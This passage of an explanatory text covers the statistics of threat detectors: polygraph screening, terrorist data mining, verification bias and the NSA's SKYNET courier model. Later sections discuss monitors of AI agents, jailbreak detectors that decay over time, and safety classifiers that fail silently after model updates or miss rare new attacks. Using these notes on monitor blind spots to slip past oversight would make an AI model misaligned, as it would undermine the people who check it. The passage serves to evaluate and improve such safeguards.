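At the first threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy. The stricter threshold raises the likelihood ratio from 5 to about 51, but 95% of the employees who fail are loyal and most of the spies pass.

Real screening would probably produce worse results than those in the table. All 57 studies that the committee used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory. In those studies the polygraph separated lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Typical screening questions, such as whether an employee has *ever* revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, are harder to answer clearly than a question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" An employee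 who once said too much at a dinner may not know the truthful answer, and may react strongly even when answering accurately. A trained spy can also try to control the responses. Some techniques for doing this worked under laboratory conditions, and spies have the strongest motive to learn them.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening. It said that if agencies used it anyway, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to start a detailed investigation, and never as grounds for deciding somebody's career. The committee knew of no follow-up test that could confirm or overturn a failed polygraph, as a biopsy can for a suspicious mammogram.

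The committee did accept another argument for keeping the polygraph. People who believe that it works may confess, or may never apply for the job, even if the test is inaccurate. But the committee worried that officials who shared this belief would relax other precautions. Congress directed the Energy Department to revamp its programme in light of the study. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to abolishing it.

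### Searching records for a terrorist pattern

After September 11, US agencies became interested in data mining, which here means searching large collections of records for patterns that predict terrorism. The records may cover purchases, travel, phone calls and website visits, and no examiner has to interpret anyone's facial expressions. However, it is difficult to know which patterns to search for.

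Jonas, then a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that terrorist attacks are too rare and too varied for an algorithm to learn a general pattern from them. A retailer can model its likely customers from millions of examples, and a bank can learn from many thousands of known card frauds a year. Jonas and Harper counted only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned and carried out differently. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme later tried to learn a pattern from the phone records of a handful of known couriers.

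One fallback is to treat any anomaly as suspicious. Jonas and Harper thought this might be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by behaving as normally as possible. The 2008 National Research Council committee also wrote that, without a definite idea of what a threatening pattern looks like, an anomalous pattern will have many more benign explanations than terrorist ones, and the false leads will exhaust the investigators. Companies can usually clear up a false alarm by phoning the customer, but analysts looking for terrorists rarely learn the truth about the people they flag, so their software has little to learn from. The committee called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

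A search made days after the attacks shows how hard it is to judge such methods. Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, used its computers to search for people in the US with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. The search produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper present this as a failure because more than 99% of the list was wrong. But by the odds formula it looks very successful, because people on the list were roughly 66,000 times as likely to be hijackers as people picked at random from a population of about 300 million that included 19 hijackers.

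Their better objection is that Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated. It is easy to fit a profile to 19 known men, and the list doesn't show whether that profile would have picked them out in August 2001 or would find the next group. The 2008 committee likewise regarded finding past terrorists as a necessary but not sufficient test for such tools, because it leaves out attacks without precedent.

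### What the defenders reply

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, answered Jonas and Harper before a US Senate committee. Taipale argued that although attacks are rare, the activities that lead up to them, such as identity theft, money transfers, front businesses, weapons purchases and visits to training camps, happen often enough for software to model them. An analyst can then look for people who match several of these models at once. Experts playing the part of terrorists can suggest further patterns, drawing on the manuals that militants publish online.

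This gets round the shortage of examples, but a model trained to find identity theft will mostly find identity thieves, and its likelihood ratio for terrorism remains unknown. The activities are also not independent. One forged identity may serve to enter the country, open a bank account and set up a company, so an ordinary fraudster could match all three models.

Taipale's other main point was that a pattern is useful if it produces "lift", meaning a higher rate of true cases among the people selected than in the population at large, even if it does not identify anyone. A shop that doubles its response rate from 2.5% to 5% by writing only to the right half of households halves its marketing costs, even though 95% of the letters still get no response. The same doubling does much less for an agency whose base rate is 1 in 100,000, because only 1 in 50,000 of the people it selects will be a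 true case.

Lift is more persuasive when officials already have a list to work through. Taipale quotes an example that Jonas had given only nine months before the paper with Harper. Hundreds of thousands of people were in the US on expired visas, and data mining could help decide which of them to pursue first. Officials already had a reason to look at everyone on that list, so the ranking only changed the order. In the general population, the ranking would be the only reason to suspect anyone. The 2008 committee also accepted patterns as a guide to where investigators should spend their time, provided that nobody was arrested, searched or denied a right because of a match alone. It saw some value even in searching for old methods, since this pushes terrorists towards ones they have not tried.

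The two sides agree most about searches that begin with a known suspect. Sharing a frequent-flyer number is weak evidence of anything, as Taipale says, but sharing one with a suspected terrorist is worth checking. Jonas and Harper recommend this kind of search. The government placed al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar on a watchlist on August 24, 2001, and the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had 30 days to open a case. Addresses, a credit card and a hotel room linked the two men to at least five other hijackers.

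This approach has a statistical advantage because few people share a credit card or a hotel room with a terrorist suspect, and the base rate among them is far higher than in the whole country. Jonas and Harper admit to some hindsight here. The method can also flag flatmates, relatives and colleagues who know nothing, and it misses anyone with no recorded link to a suspect.

Neither side had much evidence of how well the programmes had worked. Harper (2007), answering written questions on *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, told the Senate that secrecy made it difficult to determine which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. The 2008 committee found little sign that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes then in use, and asked for any evidence of their effectiveness to go to the proper oversight bodies.

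### Signs that come closer to intent

Some behaviour is more informative because it has fewer innocent explanations. The clearest case is what researchers who study targeted violence call leakage, which *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* defines as telling a third party of an intent to harm a target through an attack. That study examines the TRAP-18, a checklist that professionals use in threat assessment. The checklist also includes "pathway" behaviour, which covers research, planning and preparation for an attack.

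Attackers often tell others of their intent beforehand, which is known as leakage. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the US between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told somebody that they intended harm, and 35 had given specific plans for a mass shooting. More than half had leaked nothing, so anyone relying on leakage alone would miss them.

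A likelihood ratio also requires the share of harmless people who say such things, which a study of attackers can't provide. Suppose one person in 10,000 describes a specific plan for a shooting in a given year, as a joke, in anger or as a fantasy. In a country of 330 million, that would be 33,000 people a year, while the 35 shooters who gave specific plans average fewer than one a year. Even a statement of intent would then nearly always be a false alarm if the only aim were to find people who go on to commit a mass shooting. It would still justify a conversation, which takes little effort and can reveal a weapon, a date or a chosen target.

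*An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compared 149 averted plots with 80 completed attacks. Its published percentages and test statistic imply leakage in about 60% of the averted plots and 24% of the completed attacks. This fits the idea that people can stop an attack if they hear of it in time. But plots often come to light because somebody leaked them, so averted plots would show more leakage regardless of how well leakage predicts attacks. Neither group includes plots that the plotter kept secret and then dropped.

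A statement of intent can also come too late to act on. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 posted often on the social network Gab, but according to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a case study, he avoided stating any violent intention there until about a minute before he began. He posted less in the week before the attack and nothing on the day before it, so software looking for a burst of activity would have found a decline. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on people who kill their partners, counts behaviour as "leaking" only if it leaves time for somebody to intervene. His last post came too late to meet that definition.

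Preparation has an advantage over words as evidence, because an attacker can stay silent but usually has to acquire the means. The 2008 committee distinguished between capability and intent. Investigators judge capability from things like training and the purchase of suspect items, and they tend to judge intent from whom people talk to, what they read and which groups they support. The committee considered judgments of intent much more subjective and more dangerous to civil liberties. But capability alone is not a threat, since farmers buy fertiliser and hunters buy rifles. A purchase is evidence of a threat only when nothing else in the buyer's life explains it, or when it comes with a stated plan.

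There is less evidence on concealment. Taipale describes British forces in Northern Ireland who set up a roadblock on a main road and then watched the side roads for drivers trying to avoid it. Unlike passive observation, this gives guilty people a reason to act differently from innocent ones. Some of the research that GAO reviewed suggests that unexpected interview questions can help in a similar way, because liars have prepared for the obvious ones. But drivers may also avoid a roadblock because they have been drinking, have an unpaid fine or don't want to queue, and Taipale gives no figures for how many of those stopped were terrorists. People also hide things for privacy, and the September 11 hijackers hid very little.

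Few studies have measured warning signs among both attackers and the public, and those that have are recent. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public. The terrorists more often showed attitudes that supported crime or violence and had contact with extremism. Stressful circumstances, which feature in many accounts of why people turn to violence, were more common among the public, so in this study they were slight evidence against a person being a terrorist. No single factor predicted violent extremism. The information on the terrorists came from an existing dataset, whereas members of the public described themselves in an anonymous online survey. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, has called for dedicated work to replicate the field's influential findings, because samples are small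 and the offences are rare.

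## How a detector's error rates are measured, and how the measurements mislead

Measuring a detector's error rates requires ground truth, but testers often have to use substitutes. Many of these substitutes make detectors look better than they are.

### Where the truth comes from

One substitute for knowing a person's intent is what happened later. Studies of pretrial risk tools count defendants as violent if police re-arrest them for violence, but re-arrest depends on policing as well as on what the defendants did. And if a court jails a defendant because of a flag, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

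A study may also record a different outcome from the one that matters. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, examined studies used in American trials as evidence that specially trained police officers can recognise drug-impaired drivers. Two of the three studies counted an officer's opinion as correct if a blood or urine test found a drug. But traces of some drugs remain for days after the effects have gone, so a positive test does not show that the person was unfit to drive.

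Investigating the flagged cases gives a more direct answer, but the investigator usually knows the detector's verdict and may lean towards it. The detector can also get credit for what other evidence revealed. The officers in Kane's studies could search drivers and ask whether they had taken drugs. One study recorded 434 confessions and 682 drug predictions, so as many as 64% of the predictions may have followed a confession.

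Testers can avoid these problems by planting cases whose truth they already know, such as a mock intrusion. This shows only whether the detector catches attacks that the testers thought of, carried out by people who risk little if caught. Synthetic cases are even easier to produce, but the way they are made can leave clues to the right answer. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can foresee misconduct from the innocent-looking steps before it, using 1,000 synthetic records of agents' actions in matched ethical and unethical versions. The first drafts of the unethical versions contained telltale phrases such as "frame as", which had to be replaced. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, had a language model paraphrase harmful prompts and found that about 14–20% of a sample of the results were refusals to do the job. A detector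 could score well on such data by recognising refusals.

Recordings of staged attacks can have the same fault. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) examines a widely used kind of test, a two-hour recording of a small network during a simulated malware outbreak. In the recording, all harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. A simple rule that only counted data packets in each ten-second window beat a complex neural-network detector at low false-positive rates.

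Appeals can also reveal a detector's errors. A successful appeal is good evidence of a false flag, but many innocent people never appeal, so appeals reveal only some of the false flags. They reveal no missed threats, because people who were not flagged have nothing to appeal.

### Verification bias

If investigators check only flagged cases, they never count the threats that the detector missed. This is called verification bias, and it can badly distort the results even when investigators also check a few unflagged cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy, which determines whether they have it.

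| Scan result | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a true-positive rate of 91%. It also wrongly flagged 25 of 60 people without cancer, a false-positive rate of 42%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. If the people who had no biopsy resemble those who had one and got the same scan result, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer. Across everyone scanned, the true-positive rate is then only 57%, and the false-positive rate is 9%.

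Precision stays at 67% in both calculations because it depends only on flagged cases. An organisation that investigates its flags properly can therefore report the detector's precision with some confidence, but it knows almost nothing about the true-positive rate. If it checks no unflagged cases, the only threats it knows about are those the detector caught, so the true-positive rate appears to be 100%.

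One of Kane's studies shows how little high precision can mean. Other officers had already arrested the drivers for impaired driving, and a brief examination had then excluded anyone who did not seem drugged. Of the 173 drivers who remained, 162 (94%) had drugs in their blood. The specially trained officers declared that all 173 had drugs in their blood, and the study reported that they were right 94% of the time. But because 94% was the base rate, Kane points out, officers who tossed a coin for each driver would on average have been right in 94% of the cases they called positive.

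Medical researchers have known about verification bias for decades, but many of their studies still have it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had the bias.

A weaker check on the unflagged cases doesn't solve the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Doctors gave 57 of them the definitive test and judged the other 74 to be free of clots because no signs of one appeared later. Using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes both error rates look too low. Security organisations do something similar when they investigate flagged accounts in detail and assume that the rest are harmless because nobody has complained.

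### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in a test on n harmless cases. If its real false-positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once f is larger than about 3/n. The 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is therefore about 3/n.

Axelsson's small computer site needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. To support a claim that a detector achieves this, a tester needs to run about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm. A test of 10,000 harmless events with no false alarms is consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which at Axelsson's site would mean 30 false alarms a day and a precision of about 6%. This upper bound is 3 divided by the number of events tested, and one false alarm during the test raises it to about 4.7 divided by that number.

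The site would log 300,000 events in three days, but someone would have to confirm that none of them belonged to an intrusion. The rule also assumes that the events are independent, but 50,000 events from one backup job amount to far fewer than 50,000 independent tests.

Threats are usually much rarer than harmless cases, so estimates of the true-positive rate are even less certain. A detector that catches all ten threats in a test might catch only 74% of threats overall, at the same level of confidence. If it catches nine of the ten, the rate could be as low as 61%. Showing that a detector catches at least 99% of threats requires testing it on about 300 threats without a miss.

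Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many checked cases are needed to certify a system that acts only when it is confident, such as a moderation tool that blocks comments automatically. Certification means showing, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the system's actions are mistaken. If the real error rate is 5%, a tester needs 179 checked actions for an 80% chance of success. A separate guarantee for each of 50 groups, such as different kinds of violation, requires 450 checked actions per group. If the real error rate is 9%, close to the limit, this rises to 13,407 per group. An organisation may therefore have too little data to show that its system meets the standard, even when it does.

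### Test sets with too many threats

Researchers usually put a much higher proportion of threats into a test set than a detector would meet in real life, because a realistic set would need an enormous number of harmless cases to include enough threats. This is a sensible way to measure the true-positive and false-positive rates, but any precision calculated directly from the test set will be much too high. The correct precision can be calculated from those two rates and a realistic base rate.

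*PreAct-Bench* does this for a base rate of 8%. The 8% rows below give its results for two language models acting as monitors, and the other rows follow from the same error rates. Gemma3-27B caught 86% of the unethical cases and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct caught 73%.

| Base rate | Precision of Gemma3-27B | Precision of Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test set | 86% | 99% |
| 8% | 35% | 89% |
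| 1% | 6% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 9% |

The two monitors look fairly similar on the balanced test set, but their implied false-positive rates are about 14% and 0.8%. At low base rates, that difference largely determines the share of each monitor's alarms that are false. The true base rate is also uncertain, because the 8% figure is an estimate of the share of user queries to chatbots that are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* uses as a stand-in for how often agents misbehave.

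Another model, GPT-5.4, had 100% precision at the 8% base rate, which implies it raised no false alarms. If half of the 1,000 records were harmless, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n rule. GPT-5.4 caught 69% of the unethical cases, so at a base rate of 0.1% its precision could be as low as 10%.

### Which harmless cases

The correction works only if the harmless cases in the test resemble those the detector will meet. Arp and colleagues showed this with two detectors of malicious Android apps. They first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, a mixture researchers can easily create by accident when sampling from a large public collection. When the 1,000 malicious apps came from Google's store instead, one detector's true-positive rate fell from 96% to 85% and the other's from 88% to 73%. The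 web address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the software had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

Leaving out harmless cases that a detector tends to get wrong has a similar effect. Leong assembled harmless prompts, including computer code and creative writing, to test a safety classifier (a detector that judges whether text sent to or from a chatbot is harmful). The classifier labelled 62% of the creative-writing prompts unsafe. Leong removed those prompts before the test, which was meant to study changes in traffic. Anyone who measured the classifier's false-positive rate on the remaining prompts would miss its worst weakness.

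### How common these faults are

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers that used machine learning for security, all published at the field's four leading conferences over a decade. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten faults, and a third helped settle disagreements. The table gives the share of papers in which each fault was fully present.

| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Data that do not represent the real problem | 60% |
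| Training on information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Testing only in the laboratory | 47% |
| Unsuitable performance measures | 33% |
| Learning from accidental features of the data | 20% |
| Too little comparison with simpler methods | 20% |
| Ignoring attacks on the detector itself | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | 10% |
| Choosing settings or thresholds with the test data | 10% |
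| Ignoring the base rate when interpreting results | 10% |

Each of the 30 papers had three or more of the faults, at least in part, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. Including partial cases, 90% of the papers used unrepresentative data. The reviewers chose the papers to cover a range of topics, so the percentages are a rough guide to the whole field. They probably don't exaggerate the problem in these papers, since the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey, 77% agreed that security papers often neglect the base rate.

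### Threats that change after the test

When a detector is trained on information it would not have in real use, the problem is often timing. If researchers shuffle several years of attacks and split them at random into training and test sets, the detector learns from attacks that came after some of those it is tested on. In real use, it can learn only from past attacks.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on prompts in chronological order. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training, and 19,650 harmless prompts, collected from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive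 rate of 0.1%.

This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails with completely new attacks, because the detector would label them harmless and then learn from those labels. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. Attackers who can try variations until one gets through would probably make the detector's accuracy fall faster, and testing on a fixed set of old attacks cannot measure how much faster.

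A detector can also fail because the system it watches has changed. Some safety classifiers read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated a model update by adding noise to the embeddings. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.5, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Real updates may not cause as large a drop in AUROC. The paper describes the noise as rotating the embeddings by about one degree, but its formula for random noise, applied to 896 coordinates, gives roughly 30 degrees. The more important result is that confidence stayed high, because it means a company cannot detect this kind of failure by monitoring the classifier's confidence.

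Several groups have tried to detect such changes without labelled cases. Leong's monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample of scores from normal traffic and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. In 800 runs with four classifiers, it detected an artificial change 87% of the time. But the change consisted mostly of harmful prompts arriving in a stream of harmless ones, so the test did not show whether the monitor can detect when a classifier becomes less accurate. When Leong fed it more varied harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, notes that a detectable change in traffic need not make a detector worse, and that overall measures can hide a change confined to one group or topic.

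Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor something closer to accuracy. They train a small additional model to estimate, from a safety classifier's internal state, the chance that each verdict is wrong, and raise an alarm when likely errors become more common. They tested this monitor by gradually adding a category of harm that the additional model had not seen in training. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, across ten such categories. Repairing the system with a fixed budget of new human labels then restored the earlier standard in 79 of the 100 runs.

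However, by the time of the first alarm the new category made up 11.5% of traffic in the median run. In one of Leong's simulations, the main monitor needed the new category to reach 20% of traffic, while a slower method could detect it at 4% after about 930 prompts. These monitors respond to changes in the bulk of the traffic, so a new kind of attack that accounts for one prompt in 10,000 would barely change the totals, even if the classifier missed every instance.

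### Better measurement

The direct remedy for verification bias is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases, but this reveals less when the base rate is low. In the earlier example of an agency screening a million people, the detector flagged nine of the ten dangerous people and left 989,991 people unflagged. If the agency investigated 3,000 of those at random and found no threat, up to one in 1,000 of the unflagged people could still be dangerous, which would mean about 990 missed threats against nine caught. The agency could not tell from this audit whether the detector catches 1% of threats or all of them.

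Random audits are much more useful where threats are common, as with some kinds of fraud, but they still need large samples. In Cronin and Vickers's scan example, the corrected true-positive rate is 77% if the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans find two cancers, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none. They also simulated a study of 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had cancer, for a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. When doctors checked 10% of the patients, mostly those with high scores, the corrected AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.86 in 95% of runs. Spreading the same number of checks more evenly across the scores narrowed the range to between 0.68 and 0.82. An auditor who can make only a limited number of checks should therefore use a good part of them on cases that look harmless.

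Planted threats can supply the positives that random audits rarely find. Inserting them into live traffic without telling the analysts tests the analysts as well as the software. But planted threats can't show how well either detects kinds of threat that the staff haven't imagined, so an organisation that uses them still needs random audits.

Testers should also choose the threshold before they see the test data. A threshold chosen afterwards fits chance features of that sample, so the error rates will probably be worse on the next one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), the original version of Arp and colleagues' review, recommends setting the threshold on separate data. Sandoval and Topcu fixed their labelling budget and false-alarm allowance before their main experiments. Leong set thresholds and measured false alarms partly on the same prompts, and acknowledges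 that the resulting rates are not independent estimates.

Finally, organisations need to record the outcome of every case, including those that analysts clear, and wait long enough to learn whether the analysts were right. Mixing unflagged cases into the analysts' queue without marking them stops the flag from influencing the verdict. When acting on a flag would hide the outcome, an organisation can sometimes leave a random sample of flagged cases alone. A bank could approve a small sample of flagged low-value payments and see which ones customers dispute, at the cost of some refunds. An airport cannot test its screening this way, because letting a suspected bomber board could kill people.

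## Finding couriers in phone records: the NSA's SKYNET documents

Security agencies rarely publish error rates for software used to look for terrorists. The Intercept (2015), a news site, revealed some figures in May 2015 when it released slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides describe SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved and made calls like al-Qaeda's couriers. The agency had good reason to look for couriers, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through his phone.

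### What the software looked for

The main presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012. Its analysts started with the phones of a few known couriers and looked for others that "behave similarly". They used only metadata, such as the time and place of calls, and scanned about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Jonas and Harper recommended tracing calls outwards from known suspects. The analysts did not do this, so the software had to work at the base rate of the whole phone-using population.

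SKYNET reduced each phone's records to 80 features of travel and calling. Couriers, for example, passed through more cell-tower areas than typical users. A second presentation in the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) files lists other behaviour that interested the analysts: trips from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back, phones that only received calls, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and phones that were often switched off. A lorry driver who is short of money might do most of these things for innocent reasons.

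The analysts first averaged the known couriers' features and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. This worked badly, with error rates of 10–20% in early tests. The results were much worse when the analysts compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and didn't belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners. The NSA's analysts deserve credit for noticing that the easier comparison had made the detector look more accurate than it was.

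They then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the training data and applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone's features. The phone's score is the average of the trees' results. A forest can detect combinations that a simple average misses, such as frequent travel by someone who rarely makes calls.

To test the random forest, the analysts took seven known couriers, trained it on six of them and a sample of random phones, and checked how highly it scored the seventh. They repeated this, holding out each courier in turn. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones, which they assumed were all harmless. At the threshold that missed half of the couriers, the random forest flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

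The analysts then added training cases. They searched the reports of one NSA unit for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added and the method and type of features unchanged, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

| Method | False-positive rate when half of the couriers are missed | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
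|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Distance from average, outgoing features | 43% | |
| Distance from average, all features | 20% | |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports added | 0.008% | 21 |

### From percentages to people

A false-positive rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones produces about 99,000 false flags, and a rate of 0.008% produces about 4,400. The number of people wrongly flagged would be slightly lower, because some people have more than one phone.

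The precision depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. The table assumes one phone per courier and a detector that catches half the couriers.

| Real couriers among 55 million | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Even with 1,000 couriers, which seems a lot for a few leaders in hiding, nine flags in ten would be false at the better rate, even though the detector looks strong on paper. Its likelihood ratio is about 280 at the first rate and 6,250 at the second, compared with the 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimated for the risk tools used in American courts.

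Press reports in 2016 often got these counts wrong. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) correctly derived the 99,000 from 55 million phones, but paired the 0.008% rate with Pakistan's whole population of about 182 million. That would suggest some 14,600 false flags, more than three times the right number. SiliconANGLE (2016) wrongly matched the 99,000 to the 0.008% rate. TechRaptor correctly reported that the software would wrongly flag thousands of people, but then withdrew the claim, saying that a false-positive rate applies to the number of positive results. This correction confused the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false.

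### Seven couriers

All of these counts depend on the NSA's two error rates being accurate. The best-known critic of the rates is Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball told the technology site Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. Ball added that the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it had used the same records for both training and testing.

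Other outlets often dropped that "if" when they repeated the quote. The condition doesn't hold for the couriers, because the software never trained on the courier it was about to score. It is unclear from the slides whether it holds for the random phones. The analysts used 100,000 random phones in training and 100,000 in the test. If these were the same phones, the false-positive rates are close to worthless, because a random forest can nearly memorise the cases it learns from.

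Ball told SC Magazine, more mildly, that random forests are a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. This criticism holds however the analysts split the random phones. With seven couriers, the threshold that misses half of them sits at about the score of the middle one. Each of the NSA's false-alarm rates is therefore roughly the share of random phones that outscored one courier, and a different seven could have produced a very different figure. The 50% miss rate is just as uncertain, because a detector that catches four of seven couriers might catch anywhere from 18% to 90% of couriers in general, at 95% confidence. The analysts also tried several methods and sets of features on the same seven people and highlighted the best result, which tends to overstate accuracy.

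The seven were not a random sample of couriers either. They all worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, and when the analysts grouped phones by similarity, the leadership couriers' phones mostly ended up together. The test therefore measured whether the software could find a courier after training on six who behaved much like him. It could not show whether the software would find one who worked for somebody else, took other routes or left his phone at home. The NSA also knew about these seven already, and couriers it had never noticed may have differed in ways that made them harder to detect.

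The added training phones may not all have belonged to couriers. Their numbers came from reports that mentioned couriers, and the analysts kept only those whose travel already looked interesting. Using them trains the software to reproduce the analysts' idea of how a courier travels. If some of the reports were about the seven test couriers or their associates, the test was also easier than it looks.

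Assuming that the random phones were harmless caused little error. If there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million phones, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two. The software would flag one of them and the analysts would count it as a false alarm, making the detector look slightly worse than it was. The analysts also followed sound practice by drawing the comparison phones at random from the population the software would scan, which many of the security papers reviewed by Arp and colleagues did not do.

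The analysts had one check that didn't depend on the seven. They ran the software on all 55 million phones and found that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 with the highest scores. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, so the result clearly wasn't due to chance. But the NSA monitors people for many reasons. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone identified only as a "Sikh Extremist". The count also rose from 5 to 21 after the analysts added phones from the NSA's own reports to the training data. The agency was probably already monitoring many of those phones, and the slides don't show whether the analysts left them out of the count.

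### The journalist who travelled like a courier

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone among those that had been taken to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide gives his watchlist number and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda for years, interviewed bin Laden several times and received taped messages from him for broadcast. In December 2011 Al Jazeera showed his documentary about bin Laden's years in the region, based on interviews with people who had known him, including Taliban fighters. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist".

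The NSA has not published which features raised Zaidan's score, but a reporter on this subject could resemble a courier because both travel between the same cities to meet people who are hiding from the authorities, and both carry messages out. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan described journalists as "some sort of go-between". Unlike couriers, however, journalists make the messages public. Zaidan pointed out that he published every interview he did, and that officials could have asked him about his work at any time. His television reports showed why he travelled, but phone metadata did not include them.

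He already had a watchlist number before the software picked him out, which suggests that the government had an earlier file on him. The NSA declined to explain the basis for it. The analysts presented his high score as a success because the government already suspected him. But if he was on the list because of his contacts with militants, the listing and the score were probably the same mistake, made for related reasons, and their agreement was weak evidence that he was a militant. Human review didn't correct the mistake, since whoever wrote the slide knew that he worked for Al Jazeera and still labelled him a member of al-Qaeda.

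Files from bin Laden's compound support Zaidan's account. In 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to collect Zaidan's questions for the documentary but otherwise not interfere with how he made it. He also worried about meeting Zaidan, because somebody might be tracking journalists without their knowledge.

The Brotherhood label is harder to assess. Zaidan has since become media adviser to Syria's president, a post he still held in August 2026 (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*). In a report on reactions to his appointment, Jordan Daily implied that he was a former Brotherhood figure. Past ties to the Brotherhood would not make him an al-Qaeda courier, and no public evidence shows that he was one.

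### What the NSA did with the scores

The slides are a progress report on an experiment. The last slide describes the results as preliminary, and the analysts wrote only that the number of monitored phones near the top of the ranking was "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that the agency may since have refined or dropped the method.

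The analysts ranked the phones and looked at the top of the list, and the companion presentation describes a human analyst evaluating and prioritising the travel reports. The slides do not propose treating 99,000 people as terrorists. An agency that reads 500 files never sees most of the false flags in the earlier calculation. Senator defends this kind of crude first screen.

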